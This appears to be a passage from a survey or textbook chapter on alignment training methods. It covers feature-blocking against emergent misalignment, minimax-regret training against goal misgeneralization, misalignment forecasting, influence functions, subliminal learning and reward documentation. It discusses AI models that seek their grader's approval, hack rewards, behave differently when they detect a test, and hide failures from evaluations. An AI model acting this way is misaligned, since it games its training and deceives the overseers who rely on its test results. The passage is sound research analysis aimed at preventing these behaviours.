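*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) preserved performance on the task better by restricting a few features instead of deleting directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared Llama 3.1-8B before and after training on bad financial advice, and from the features that had changed, they selected 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They then repeated the training with a penalty that applied only when one of these features moved beyond its original level in the harmful direction.

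Penalizing the same 20 features worked for bad advice on health, law, careers and other subjects. Across six areas, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93%. Incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. The method gave a better trade-off than four alternatives, including a penalty on any departure from the original model's outputs.

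With longer training, the misalignment gradually came back, even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the one they were restricting, so later layers were not solely responsible. They searched the restricted layer again and found other features that could produce the same behaviour, and blocking those as well kept misalignment lower. The model had apparently learned another way to represent what the penalty discouraged. To find the features, they also needed a model that was already misaligned in a way they could recognise.

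Gilligan-Lee and colleagues offer a way to find the direction without labels. They fine-tune a model normally, take the strongest single direction in the resulting change to its weights, and discard that model. They then train again from the start, removing this direction from each update:

g′ = g − ⟨g, D⟩D

where g is the update that training would otherwise make and D is the direction, scaled to length 1. This resembles the formula for concept editing, but it leaves whatever the model already knew about the concept intact and only prevents training from adding to it. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, the method removed all measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance. In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold.

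Nadaf also removed directions from the updates and found no effect, with misalignment at 26.6% against 26.7%. The two experiments used different models, but where the directions came from may matter more. Nadaf took them from the activations of a model before fine-tuning, while Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took theirs from the changes that fine-tuning made.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method assumes that the unwanted lesson is the strongest and most uniform part of what the model learns. This is plausible when every example comes from the same malicious character, which safety training had taught the model to avoid. If the intended lesson were the strongest, the method would remove that instead. They recommend inspecting the direction before removing it, so someone still has to decide whether it is unwanted.

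The choice of which features to block affects how well a model performs. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports that blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved a medical language model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The researchers could tell which features were related to artefacts because they knew what the model was supposed to predict.

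### When the unwanted thing is a goal

Race, length and a reckless character are all easier to remove than a goal, because a goal depends partly on how a model uses its other concepts. Removing the concept of a wall from the CoinRun agent's activations might stop it from seeking walls, but the agent also needs that concept to recognise walls as obstacles. Likewise, a model needs some concept of a grader to seek its grader's approval, but it also needs one to write software tests for a user. In both cases the fault lies in what the model values, which may not correspond to any single direction in its activations.

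The experiments on emergent misalignment come closest to removing a goal, but they measured how often a model gave harmful answers, not whether it would work towards a harmful outcome if the easiest way to reach it were blocked. The misbehaviour was also common and easy to provoke, so the researchers could see whether a method had worked. If a goal appears only in rare conditions, a developer might remove the wrong direction and see the same good behaviour as before.

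Even removing the right feature may not be enough. If a developer could stop the CoinRun agent from learning to value the wall, the agent could still learn to run right, which would also earn full reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues changed 2% of the levels, which made both wrong goals less rewarding without anyone having to find either one in the network.

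## Training for the worst-off group or environment

In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels with the coin always at the end learned to run to the end rather than to get the coin. Langosco and colleagues fixed this by adding a few training levels with the coin somewhere else. Worst-group training, a fairness tool, gives rare cases like these more weight.

### From minority groups to new populations

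Suppose the lender's model makes the wrong decision for 5% of applicants in group X and 40% in group Y. If 90% of applicants belong to group X and the rest to group Y, its overall error rate is 8.5%. If the bank then opens a branch in a city where 90% belong to group Y, the model will make the wrong decision for 36.5% of applicants there. Unfairness between groups is therefore also a sign that the model may do badly under distribution shift, when the cases it is used on differ from the cases it was trained on.

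Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and worst-group training minimises the largest group loss:

average: min Σ p_g L_g  worst group: min max_g L_g

Here L_g is the model's loss on group g, and p_g is that group's share of the training data. The average loss on any mix of these groups is at most the worst group's loss, so a limit on the worst-group loss also limits the average loss on every mix. This limit does not extend to a group that never appeared in training. The objective also does not require equal outcomes, so the resulting model could still fail the four-fifths rule.

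Suppose the coin is at the right-hand end in 95% of CoinRun levels and elsewhere in the other 5%, and let the loss be the share of levels in which the agent misses the coin. The table compares an agent that always runs right with one that seeks the coin but misses it in 6% of levels.

| Agent | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs right | about 0 | about 1 | about 0.05 | about 1 |
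| Seeks the coin | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The average objective slightly favours the agent with the wrong goal, while the worst-group objective strongly favours the coin-seeker. With practice the coin-seeker might stop failing, and then both objectives would favour it. But switching from running right to seeking the coin would still reduce the average loss by only 0.05, and training might end before the agent switched.

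Worst-group training may not help large networks. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020) that it made little difference to networks that could fit their training data perfectly, because the loss was close to zero in every group. These networks still did badly on new examples from the minority groups. Worst-group training did help when combined with stronger regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data so closely.

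### Finding the groups

Worst-group training needs a group label for every example, but people would label CoinRun levels by the coin's position only if they already suspected that it mattered. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, inferred the groups instead. They trained a first model in the ordinary way, then searched for the grouping of the training examples that made the relation between the model's predictions and the correct answers differ most from group to group. They then trained a second model to rely on patterns that held in all the inferred groups.

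In CoinRun, the levels where an ordinary agent fails would reveal the second group. The approach therefore depends on the first model learning the wrong thing and on the training data containing some examples that expose the mistake.

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, without reference to groups. *Domain Adaptation Meets Individual Fairness* (Mukherjee, Petersen and colleagues, 2022) showed that enforcing it can improve accuracy in a new population if the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. CoinRun meets this condition because the coin was the source of reward throughout. But somebody has to define similarity, and a definition that counted two levels as similar because their walls matched would encourage the agent to ignore the coin.

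### Minimax regret

The most direct alignment counterpart treats every training level as its own group. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measure an agent's failure in a level by its regret, which is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

The regret of a policy π in level θ is the highest expected reward any policy could earn there minus V(π; θ), the expected reward of π. If the best policy would earn 0.9 in some level and the agent earns 0.2, the agent's regret is 0.7. In a level that no policy can solve, all agents do equally badly, so every agent's regret is zero. An objective based only on the lowest reward would concentrate on such levels and could leave a wrong goal in place.

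Training then has two sides. An adversary, which is a program that selects levels, looks for those where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce its regret in them:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

where Λ is a distribution over levels. The regret of an agent that runs right is highest when the coin is somewhere else, so the adversary selects more levels like that. Nobody has to specify that the coin's position matters.

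Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about this, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal can fall well short of the best reward there. The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which in practice only gets within some distance ε of the best average reward. If distinguishing levels make up no more than a share ε of training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still come that close, and so count as a success. If the coin is elsewhere in 5% of levels, for example, an ε of 0.05 is enough for this to happen. The theorem does not show that this outcome is likely.

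The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best possible reward on every mix of the levels available to the adversary. The agent can see which level it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum has regret of at most ε in each level, so its average regret over any mix is also at most ε. A slightly different bound applies when the agent sees only part of the level.

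Both the guarantee and the method assume that the developer can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward in those levels is correct.

### Mice in mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the method in three grid worlds where a mouse moves through a maze. In the first, the mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting ones it does not need.

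The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the mice on distinguishing levels only. The baseline was domain randomization, which draws training levels at random from a fixed distribution. One regret-based method stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained the mice on those. A second method, ACCEL, also randomly edited the stored levels to produce similar ones.

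Both methods require a value for the highest possible reward in a level. The researchers tried estimating it as the highest reward the mouse had earned there, and also calculating it exactly with an algorithm that solves the maze.

With domain randomization, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner and key environments unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the dish environment, about 1% was enough. In the corner environment, all the regret-based versions taught the mouse the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact maximum did so in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, including 1 in 100,000.

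The highest possible reward is rarely known exactly outside a toy maze, and estimating it caused the clearest failure. In the environment with keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. A mouse seldom earns a high reward by luck in a level with few chests, so the estimate of the best possible reward was too low. This made the regret look small, and the adversary chose the wrong levels. The same problem could arise with many misgeneralized goals, because an agent that never pursues the intended goal provides no evidence of how much reward it would bring.

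The results also undermine using CoinRun as a rule of thumb. Distinguishing levels were effective there at 2% of training, but two of the three mazes needed about five times that share under ordinary training. A developer has no obvious way to know the threshold in advance.

### When every environment agrees

If the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, running right has zero regret everywhere, and the worst case gives no signal. Storing difficult levels for replay does not help either, because the store contains only levels that training has already produced. In the mazes, ACCEL could still prevent goal misgeneralization when the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, but only if its random edits could create them. The developer must build a level generator that can move the cheese, but does not have to suspect that moving it will matter. This requirement is much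 weaker than the list of features that most other fairness tools need.

This is still demanding for a language model. To catch Shah and colleagues' scheduling assistant, the generator would have to produce a pandemic scenario, and the grader would have to score the assistant correctly in it. If the grader makes mistakes, minimax training can do harm. In Friedl and colleagues' code example, if the engineer's judgement sets the reward, a model that reports faults the engineer cannot see gets less reward than one that says what the engineer believes. The honest model has high regret on exactly these cases, so the adversary would select them, and training on them would remove the model's honesty.

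A sufficiently capable model that does whatever its grader rewards has no regret in any environment. Minimax regret training can therefore remove a goal like "run right", which fails in some environments, but not the goal of satisfying the grader.

### Could variety make things worse?

More varied training may even encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The researchers tested the framework on several training pipelines and models.

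Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe a related mechanism with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read off a model's answers, the change in its average level after one training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait and ω is the factor by which the step changes that answer's probability. Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and a step makes each of those 1.18 times as likely and every other answer 0.98 times as likely. The covariance is 0.018, and the share rises to 11.8%. The reward need not mention the trait. It is enough that answers with the trait tend to score well.

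Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the training hints were right, from 10% to 90%. A hint that is right half the time helps a model that is bad at arithmetic, since guessing among four options is right only a quarter of the time. Over 100 training steps, the sum of the covariances closely matched the change in how often wrong hints swayed the model.

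The equation holds for any training step, so it cannot explain why reward-seeking answers would score well. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, adds assumptions that could explain it. In each environment, the model either reasons about how to get reward or relies on a local skill that suits that environment. Reward-seeking starts out rare, but it earns more reward than local skills at first, and practising it in one environment makes it more likely in others, while local skills hardly transfer. Under these assumptions, a wide enough variety of environments makes reward-seeking dominant however rare it was at the start, though a rarer start requires more variety.

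For example, splitting 10,000 training episodes evenly over 10 environments gives each environment-specific skill 1,000 episodes of practice, while splitting them over 1,000 environments gives each only 10. A strategy that transfers perfectly benefits from all 10,000 episodes in both cases.

This argument shows that variety favours general strategies over local ones, but doing what the user wants is a general strategy too, as well as reward-seeking. Where the grader rewards what users want, variety alone gives no reason to expect one over the other. A reward-seeker gains an advantage where the grader is wrong and the model can tell. Adding environments could therefore make the problem worse if their graders go unchecked, but might not if the graders are accurate.

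There is little experimental evidence. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during one o3 training run, which fits the prediction. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. A null result from this method is weak evidence, though. Neither experiment compared more varied with less varied training, so neither tests the prediction directly.

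### Many requirements in place of one reward

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, are more optimistic about variety. They propose to replace the single training objective with a large collection of specific requirements and to ask whether a model that meets some of them also meets others it has not encountered. Each requirement has a loss ℓ, a distribution D of situations in which it applies, and a threshold τ for acceptable loss. The aim is to find a model h that minimises the probability of violating a randomly drawn requirement:

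P[ E ℓ(h, x) > τ ]

where the expectation is over situations x from D.

Their main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. One model might predict ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better than another but respond much worse to hazards, and still have the better average score because hazards are so rare. If avoiding hazards is a separate requirement, better imitation cannot make up for failing it. Worst-group training is used for the same reason, but here requirements take the place of groups, and a model gains nothing by improving on a requirement it already meets.

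Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer a guarantee about testing. The developer fixes the model, draws new requirements at random, tests each on fresh examples and accepts the model only if it passes them all. With losses between 0 and 1, the numbers needed are

requirements: 2 ln(1/δ)/ε  examples for each: ln 2/(2γ²)

A model that violates more than a fraction ε of all requirements by more than γ is then accepted with probability at most δ. For ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, this takes 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples. These numbers do not depend on the model's size or how it was trained. If 5% of the requirements put the coin away from the wall, the chance that 120 draws include none of them is only about 0.2%.

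A second guarantee covers training, using an algorithm adapted from fair classification. In each round, the developer trains a model on a weighted mix of the requirements and measures how far it exceeds each threshold. The developer then multiplies the weight of requirement i by exp(ηv_i), where v_i is the measured excess and η sets the step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1 for the next round. Each time the final system runs, it uses one of these models, chosen at random.

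The proof assumes that a single model could meet every requirement by some margin, and that each round of training produces a nearly optimal model for that round's weights. If training achieves a weighted average loss at least 0.1 below the thresholds in every round, the bound requires about 24,000 rounds to meet 100 requirements with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, but anything close to that number would take too much compute for a large language model. The guarantee also applies only to the average over the random choice of model, so an individual model in the collection could still badly violate a requirement.

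Neither guarantee shows that the requirements capture what people want. For example, if nobody writes a requirement in which the coin moves, the agent that runs to the right passes all 120 tests. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open whether the requirements capture this, and when a model trained on some requirements will meet others.

They regard success on unseen requirements as a defence against reward hacking. This is reasonable for a model that has learned to exploit a flaw in one test, since the next test probably won't have the same flaw. But a capable reward-seeker could work out what each new requirement rewards and meet it too. If it can also tell test examples from real use, then real use falls outside the distribution that the guarantee covers. A developer could make the test more informative by scoring some of the held-out requirements with a more careful grader than the one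 used in training, on cases where the two are known to disagree. A model that aims to score well with the training grader should do worse on those cases than one that aims to do the task.

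## Dataset documentation and forecasts from training data

Worst-group training can correct a wrong goal only if the training data includes cases that expose it. Someone who knew the data well could look for such cases before training starts. Fairness researchers have proposed a standard format for documenting datasets that would make this easier.

### What a datasheet records

Electronic components come with datasheets that give their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed doing the same for datasets. To write a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer seven groups of questions: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, how they distribute it and who maintains it.

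Gebru and colleagues intend datasheets to prevent harm at two points. The creators read all the questions before they collect any data, so they can change their plans if a question exposes a problem. Later, other people can use the answers to judge whether the finished dataset suits their task. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the process because they want creators to think about the questions.

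A datasheet for the lender's old loans would record which city and years they came from, and that the lender has repayment data only for applicants it approved. A lender elsewhere could then see that a model trained on these loans might not suit its own applicants.

For misgeneralized goals, the most useful question is whether the dataset is a representative sample of some larger set. If the creators of CoinRun's training levels answered it carefully, they would mention that the coin is always next to the right-hand wall. But they would first have to realise that the coin's position might matter, and the question's only example of coverage is geographic.

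Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that dataset creators cannot anticipate every use of a dataset and often lack the demographic information needed to find bias. A datasheet also does not prove what the data contains. When the researchers tested early versions of the datasheet questions with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics that were in a separate section. The final version spreads these questions across the other sections.

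Some evidence suggests that datasheets help people notice problems. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked engineers to think aloud as they worked with unfamiliar data for facial recognition. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one. However, engineers already know that a face dataset with few dark-skinned people is likely to cause trouble. They have much less experience with how regularities in a dataset become goals in a trained model.

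### How complete the documentation is

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined the dataset documentation on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing datasets and models, as of March 2023. Only 7,433 of 24,065 datasets had any text in their dataset card, the platform's version of a datasheet, but these accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the datasets with cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had all five recommended sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Even in the top 100 cards, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

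*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025; first published in 2023) manually checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets from four platforms. Very few provided more than half of the recommended information. The table shows some of the recommended items.

| Information | Datasets that provide it |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the data for | 95% |
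| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the creators collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned and labelled it | 39% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Possible effects on the people in the data | 0% |

Some of the items that are documented least often would be the most useful for alignment. For example, a developer could see from the collection dates that all the training requests for Shah and colleagues' scheduling assistant came from before the pandemic. Documentation may have improved since 2023, but both studies checked only whether information was present, so some of the information they counted may be wrong.

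### The same flaw with different results

Even a complete and accurate datasheet is useful only if a reader can predict from it what a model will learn. Emergent misalignment shows how hard this can be. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, the insecure code that made Betley and colleagues' models malicious had no such effect when users in the training data requested it for educational purposes. A datasheet describing the data as Python answers with security flaws would fit both the harmful and harmless versions. A more thorough one would mention the educational purpose, but before the experiment few readers would have known how much it mattered.

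*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports similar results after training GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields besides coding, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so a reviewer cannot assume that the most blatant errors are the most dangerous.

The outcome also depends on what else is in the training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two models on each of three kinds of bad advice known to cause emergent misalignment, but mixed in ordinary chat data. Only one of the six resulting models became notably misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. The paper attributes this weak effect to the chat data. A datasheet for the bad advice would have been the same with or without the chat data.

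### Forecasting misalignment before training

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tests whether AI systems can predict such results by reading the data. Each question in the benchmark concerns a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster estimates the probability that training the model on the dataset will make the failure meaningfully more common. The benchmark has over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

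Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 answers that show a particular fault subtly enough to get past a safety monitor. Six contain ordinary questions with sound answers. The other 16 come from two real collections of training data. Some of these are clean, and in the rest faulty examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the total.

To find out which failures actually emerged, Chen and colleagues trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode. In one question about reward hacking, a student wants help with a research paper and plans to judge the advice by the number of relevant references. The misaligned option is to add as many references as possible, relevant or not. The researchers counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose misaligned options significantly more often than before training and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning would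 explain.

The test set used the five most capable models, along with datasets not used to build the forecasters. The failure appeared in about 22% of its 426 cases. When Chen and colleagues asked 17 frontier models directly, their forecasts had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Models that forecast the effects of their own training scored 0.448.

A more structured method did much better. An AI auditor searches the dataset and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns, and a model uses the report to score how coherently the data pushes towards each failure mode. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, then combines four numbers:

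- the score for the failure mode in question
- the highest score for any failure mode
- how often this failure emerged in earlier training runs on other models and datasets
- how often the target model chose the misaligned answers before training

This method reached an AUROC of 0.801. Its probabilities were also fairly accurate, with a Brier score of 0.134. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it did not. Forecasting the overall rate of 22% every time would score about 0.17, so the improvement is moderate. When Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than the score from always forecasting 22%.

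The method gives little information about which goal a model will learn. Of the two scores based on reading the data, the formula relied almost entirely on the highest score for any failure mode. It therefore mostly detects data that will corrupt a model in general, then adjusts for how common each failure usually is. This is useful for emergent misalignment, where a narrow flaw has broad effects.

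CoinRun differs because none of its training levels contains a mistake. Neither do Mishra and colleagues' maths problems, in which the correct answer was always option A. An auditor looking for corrupting content would find every example acceptable. To find the flaw, it would have to notice that the correct answer was always in the same position and guess that a model might learn that position. An AI auditor with search tools might do this, but none of the faulty datasets in the benchmark is described as having this kind of flaw.

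Like incentive analysis, forecasting happens before training, so evaluation awareness cannot affect it directly. But the benchmark's answers come from testing trained models, and if a model hid a failure in those tests, a correct forecast of that failure would count as wrong. Chen and colleagues have tried only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, on datasets of 1,000 examples.

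### Removing the flagged examples

A forecast is more useful if it helps a developer fix the data. Chen and colleagues gave a classifier the forecaster's scores and reasoning, and had it remove examples that showed the predicted failures. They tried this on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a real training dataset, all of which had passed content moderation. On the multiple-choice tests, models trained on the remaining data showed the least added misalignment in all four cases, though in one case they tied with models trained on data filtered by a classifier that had not seen the forecasts.

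It is less clear that the method removed the right examples. Removing half the data at random worsened the results for three of the four models, but when Chen and colleagues randomly removed only as many examples as their method had, the comparison was mixed.

The benefit of filtering was also uncertain in open conversation. In tests of GPT-4.1 with Petri, an automated tool that holds long conversations with a model to look for bad behaviour, training raised the misalignment score by 0.09 with the filtered data and by 0.13 with the original data, a difference within the margin of error. The filter was based on multiple-choice results, which may not carry over to conversations.

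### Tracing behaviour back to examples

Other methods start with a trained model that misbehaves and look for the training examples responsible. The standard tool is the influence function, which estimates how a behaviour would change if training gave slightly more weight to an example z:

influence of z = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

φ measures the behaviour, such as the probability of a harmful answer, and ℓ(z) is the model's loss on the example. The gradient ∇ shows how each quantity changes with the model's weights, and H accounts for the curvature of the training loss.

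Suppose a model has only two weights, and we ignore H. If ∇φ is (2, 1) and ∇ℓ(z) is (−1, −1), then training on z moves the weights in the direction (1, 1) to reduce the loss. The influence is 2 + 1 = 3, so the example makes the harmful answer more likely. An example with ∇ℓ(z) = (1, −2) has no influence because its effects through the two weights cancel.

One difficulty is that a harmful answer also contains content unrelated to the harm. In one example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned model encourages a user to take violent revenge, but also mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech law. Grouped by subject, the training examples that ordinary influence functions ranked as most influential were mainly about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When *Concept Influence* replaced φ with the strength of a direction in the model's activations that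 represents an "evil" character, the main subjects became historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

Kowal and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. They removed the examples it scored highest, retrained the model and measured how evil the model's answers were. The method worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four but was just as slow, taking about 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples.

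A much simpler filter, which measures how far each example's activations lie along the evil direction, took less than a minute. It sometimes failed completely on maths solutions with mistakes, probably because such mistakes do not look evil, but it did very well on a real collection of assistant conversations. Training on all the English data raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the filter rated safest raised the score only to 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. This filter does not require a fine-tuned model, so a developer could also use it before training.

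In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied data in which every example was bad. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, then retrained it with different fifths of the data removed. They compared influence functions with WildGuard, an existing classifier of harmful text that needs no access to the model.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
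|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| The 20% WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| The 20% WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

The examples differ in their effects, but removing the worst fifth still left a badly misaligned model. Even training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it.

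WildGuard's harmfulness score was more useful than it appears from the table. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, filtering by this score changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering by influence. The score also identified the bad advice almost perfectly. A developer who suspects that some harmful text has got into ordinary data could therefore start with a classifier, which takes less compute, and use influence functions if every example looks equally bad.

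Influence scores carried over only partly from one model to another. For car advice, the correlation between different models' scores was usually between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice it was sometimes negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A datasheet therefore could not give each example a single danger rating that holds for every model. Paulo and colleagues also could not explain what made some examples worse. The influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score.

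A developer needs an example or a measure of the bad behaviour to use influence functions, so an audit has to find any hidden behaviour first. Influence functions would also be little help with CoinRun, even after someone had seen the agent ignore the coin. Every training level rewarded running right, so removing the most influential levels would leave more of the same kind. The agent needed levels with the coin somewhere else, and ranking the existing data cannot reveal missing examples.

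### Traits in data that never mentions them

All of these methods assume that the data contains some sign of what a model will learn from it. The strongest objection to this assumption is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed outputs that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's.

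A datasheet could accurately describe this dataset as lists of three-digit numbers, and neither a person nor an AI auditor would be likely to find anything about cats in them. The entry on how the creators collected the data would be more useful, because it should name the model that produced the numbers. If someone later found a fault in that model, they would know which datasets to distrust, but until then the entry would give no reason for concern.

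Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reply that the effect depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, known as the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 has only 16,000.

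Nief and colleagues found that preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both faded at higher ranks, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. They suggest that at some ranks the model matches the teacher's choice of digits by learning something entangled with the teacher's preference.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In one experiment, the teacher had a preference for wolves and the student was a version of Qwen, whose default prompt gives its name and maker. After fine-tuning with this prompt at rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Applying the correction only while the model processed the word "Qwen"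 preserved most of the effect for both animals tested.

This reply weakens the objection considerably, but some of the conditions it describes are common. LoRA is popular because it uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, and developers often keep the same system prompt in training and use. The effect can also be very strong. When both prompts introduced the student as ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers. Cloud and colleagues had found reliable transfer in models they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public, so Nief and colleagues studied small open-weight models instead. Their results are good evidence that full fine-tuning prevents the transfer of simple preferences in those models, but they did not test larger models or more complicated goals.

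If a model wrote the data, the datasheet should name the model and record the instructions it was given. To judge the risk, a developer would also need to know the fine-tuning method and the prompts used in training, which are part of the training run, not the dataset.

### Documenting rewards and environments

In reinforcement learning, an agent produces much of its training data through its own actions, so there may be no fixed dataset to describe. What the agent learns depends on the environments it acts in and on how the grader scores its actions. Faults in this process can also affect the agent's behavior more broadly. Paulo and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that training that involved reward hacking led to emergent misalignment.

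*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a form of documentation for reinforcement learning systems. A Reward Report has six sections, covering the system's basic details, what its designers want to optimise and why, how it affects people and institutions, its technical implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance.

Several of the entries are directly relevant to misgeneralized goals. Designers list the measures that make up the reward, along with any others they monitor but chose not to reward, and explain the choice. They describe known cases of reward hacking in similar systems and how their own design avoids them. They also describe what the agent can observe and do, and any ways the environment behaved differently than they expected. In the evaluation section, they compare how the agent behaves under alternative designs, where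 applicable.

Gilbert and colleagues expect designers to revise the report after release. The report lists events that should lead to a new review, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold, and includes a log of changes and the reasons for them. Revisions matter because a deployed system can change the data it is later trained on. For instance, a lender that retrains its model every year will not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

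Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve from user feedback. Meta had already published the underlying language model and documentation for it. The Reward Report adds questions about how often Meta would retrain the chatbot, what outputs would make the company take it offline and who could veto its public operation. Gilbert and colleagues also wrote reports for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic controller. These show that the format can fit very different systems, but they don't test whether writing a report prevents failures.

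A Reward Report for CoinRun would show nothing wrong with the reward. Its description of the environment could reveal the problem, but only if it included where the coin was. To rely less on someone noticing this, designers could have software list every property that stays the same across the training levels. The list might be short enough to check for a simple game, but for a language model that works on millions of different tasks, it would be too long, and most of the entries would be harmless.

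Graders may be easier to document. For each one, a developer could record what it measures, how often it disagrees with careful human judgement, and on what kinds of task. The known disagreements would show auditors where to test for reward-seeking.

Publishing such a list could do harm if it ended up in a later model's training data. Højmark and colleagues changed models' behaviour by training them on invented documents about what a grader rewards. Real documents might have a similar effect, and a reward-seeking model could use them to find the tasks on which its grader makes mistakes. Developers could try to keep these reports out of their training data, or share the most sensitive parts only with auditors.
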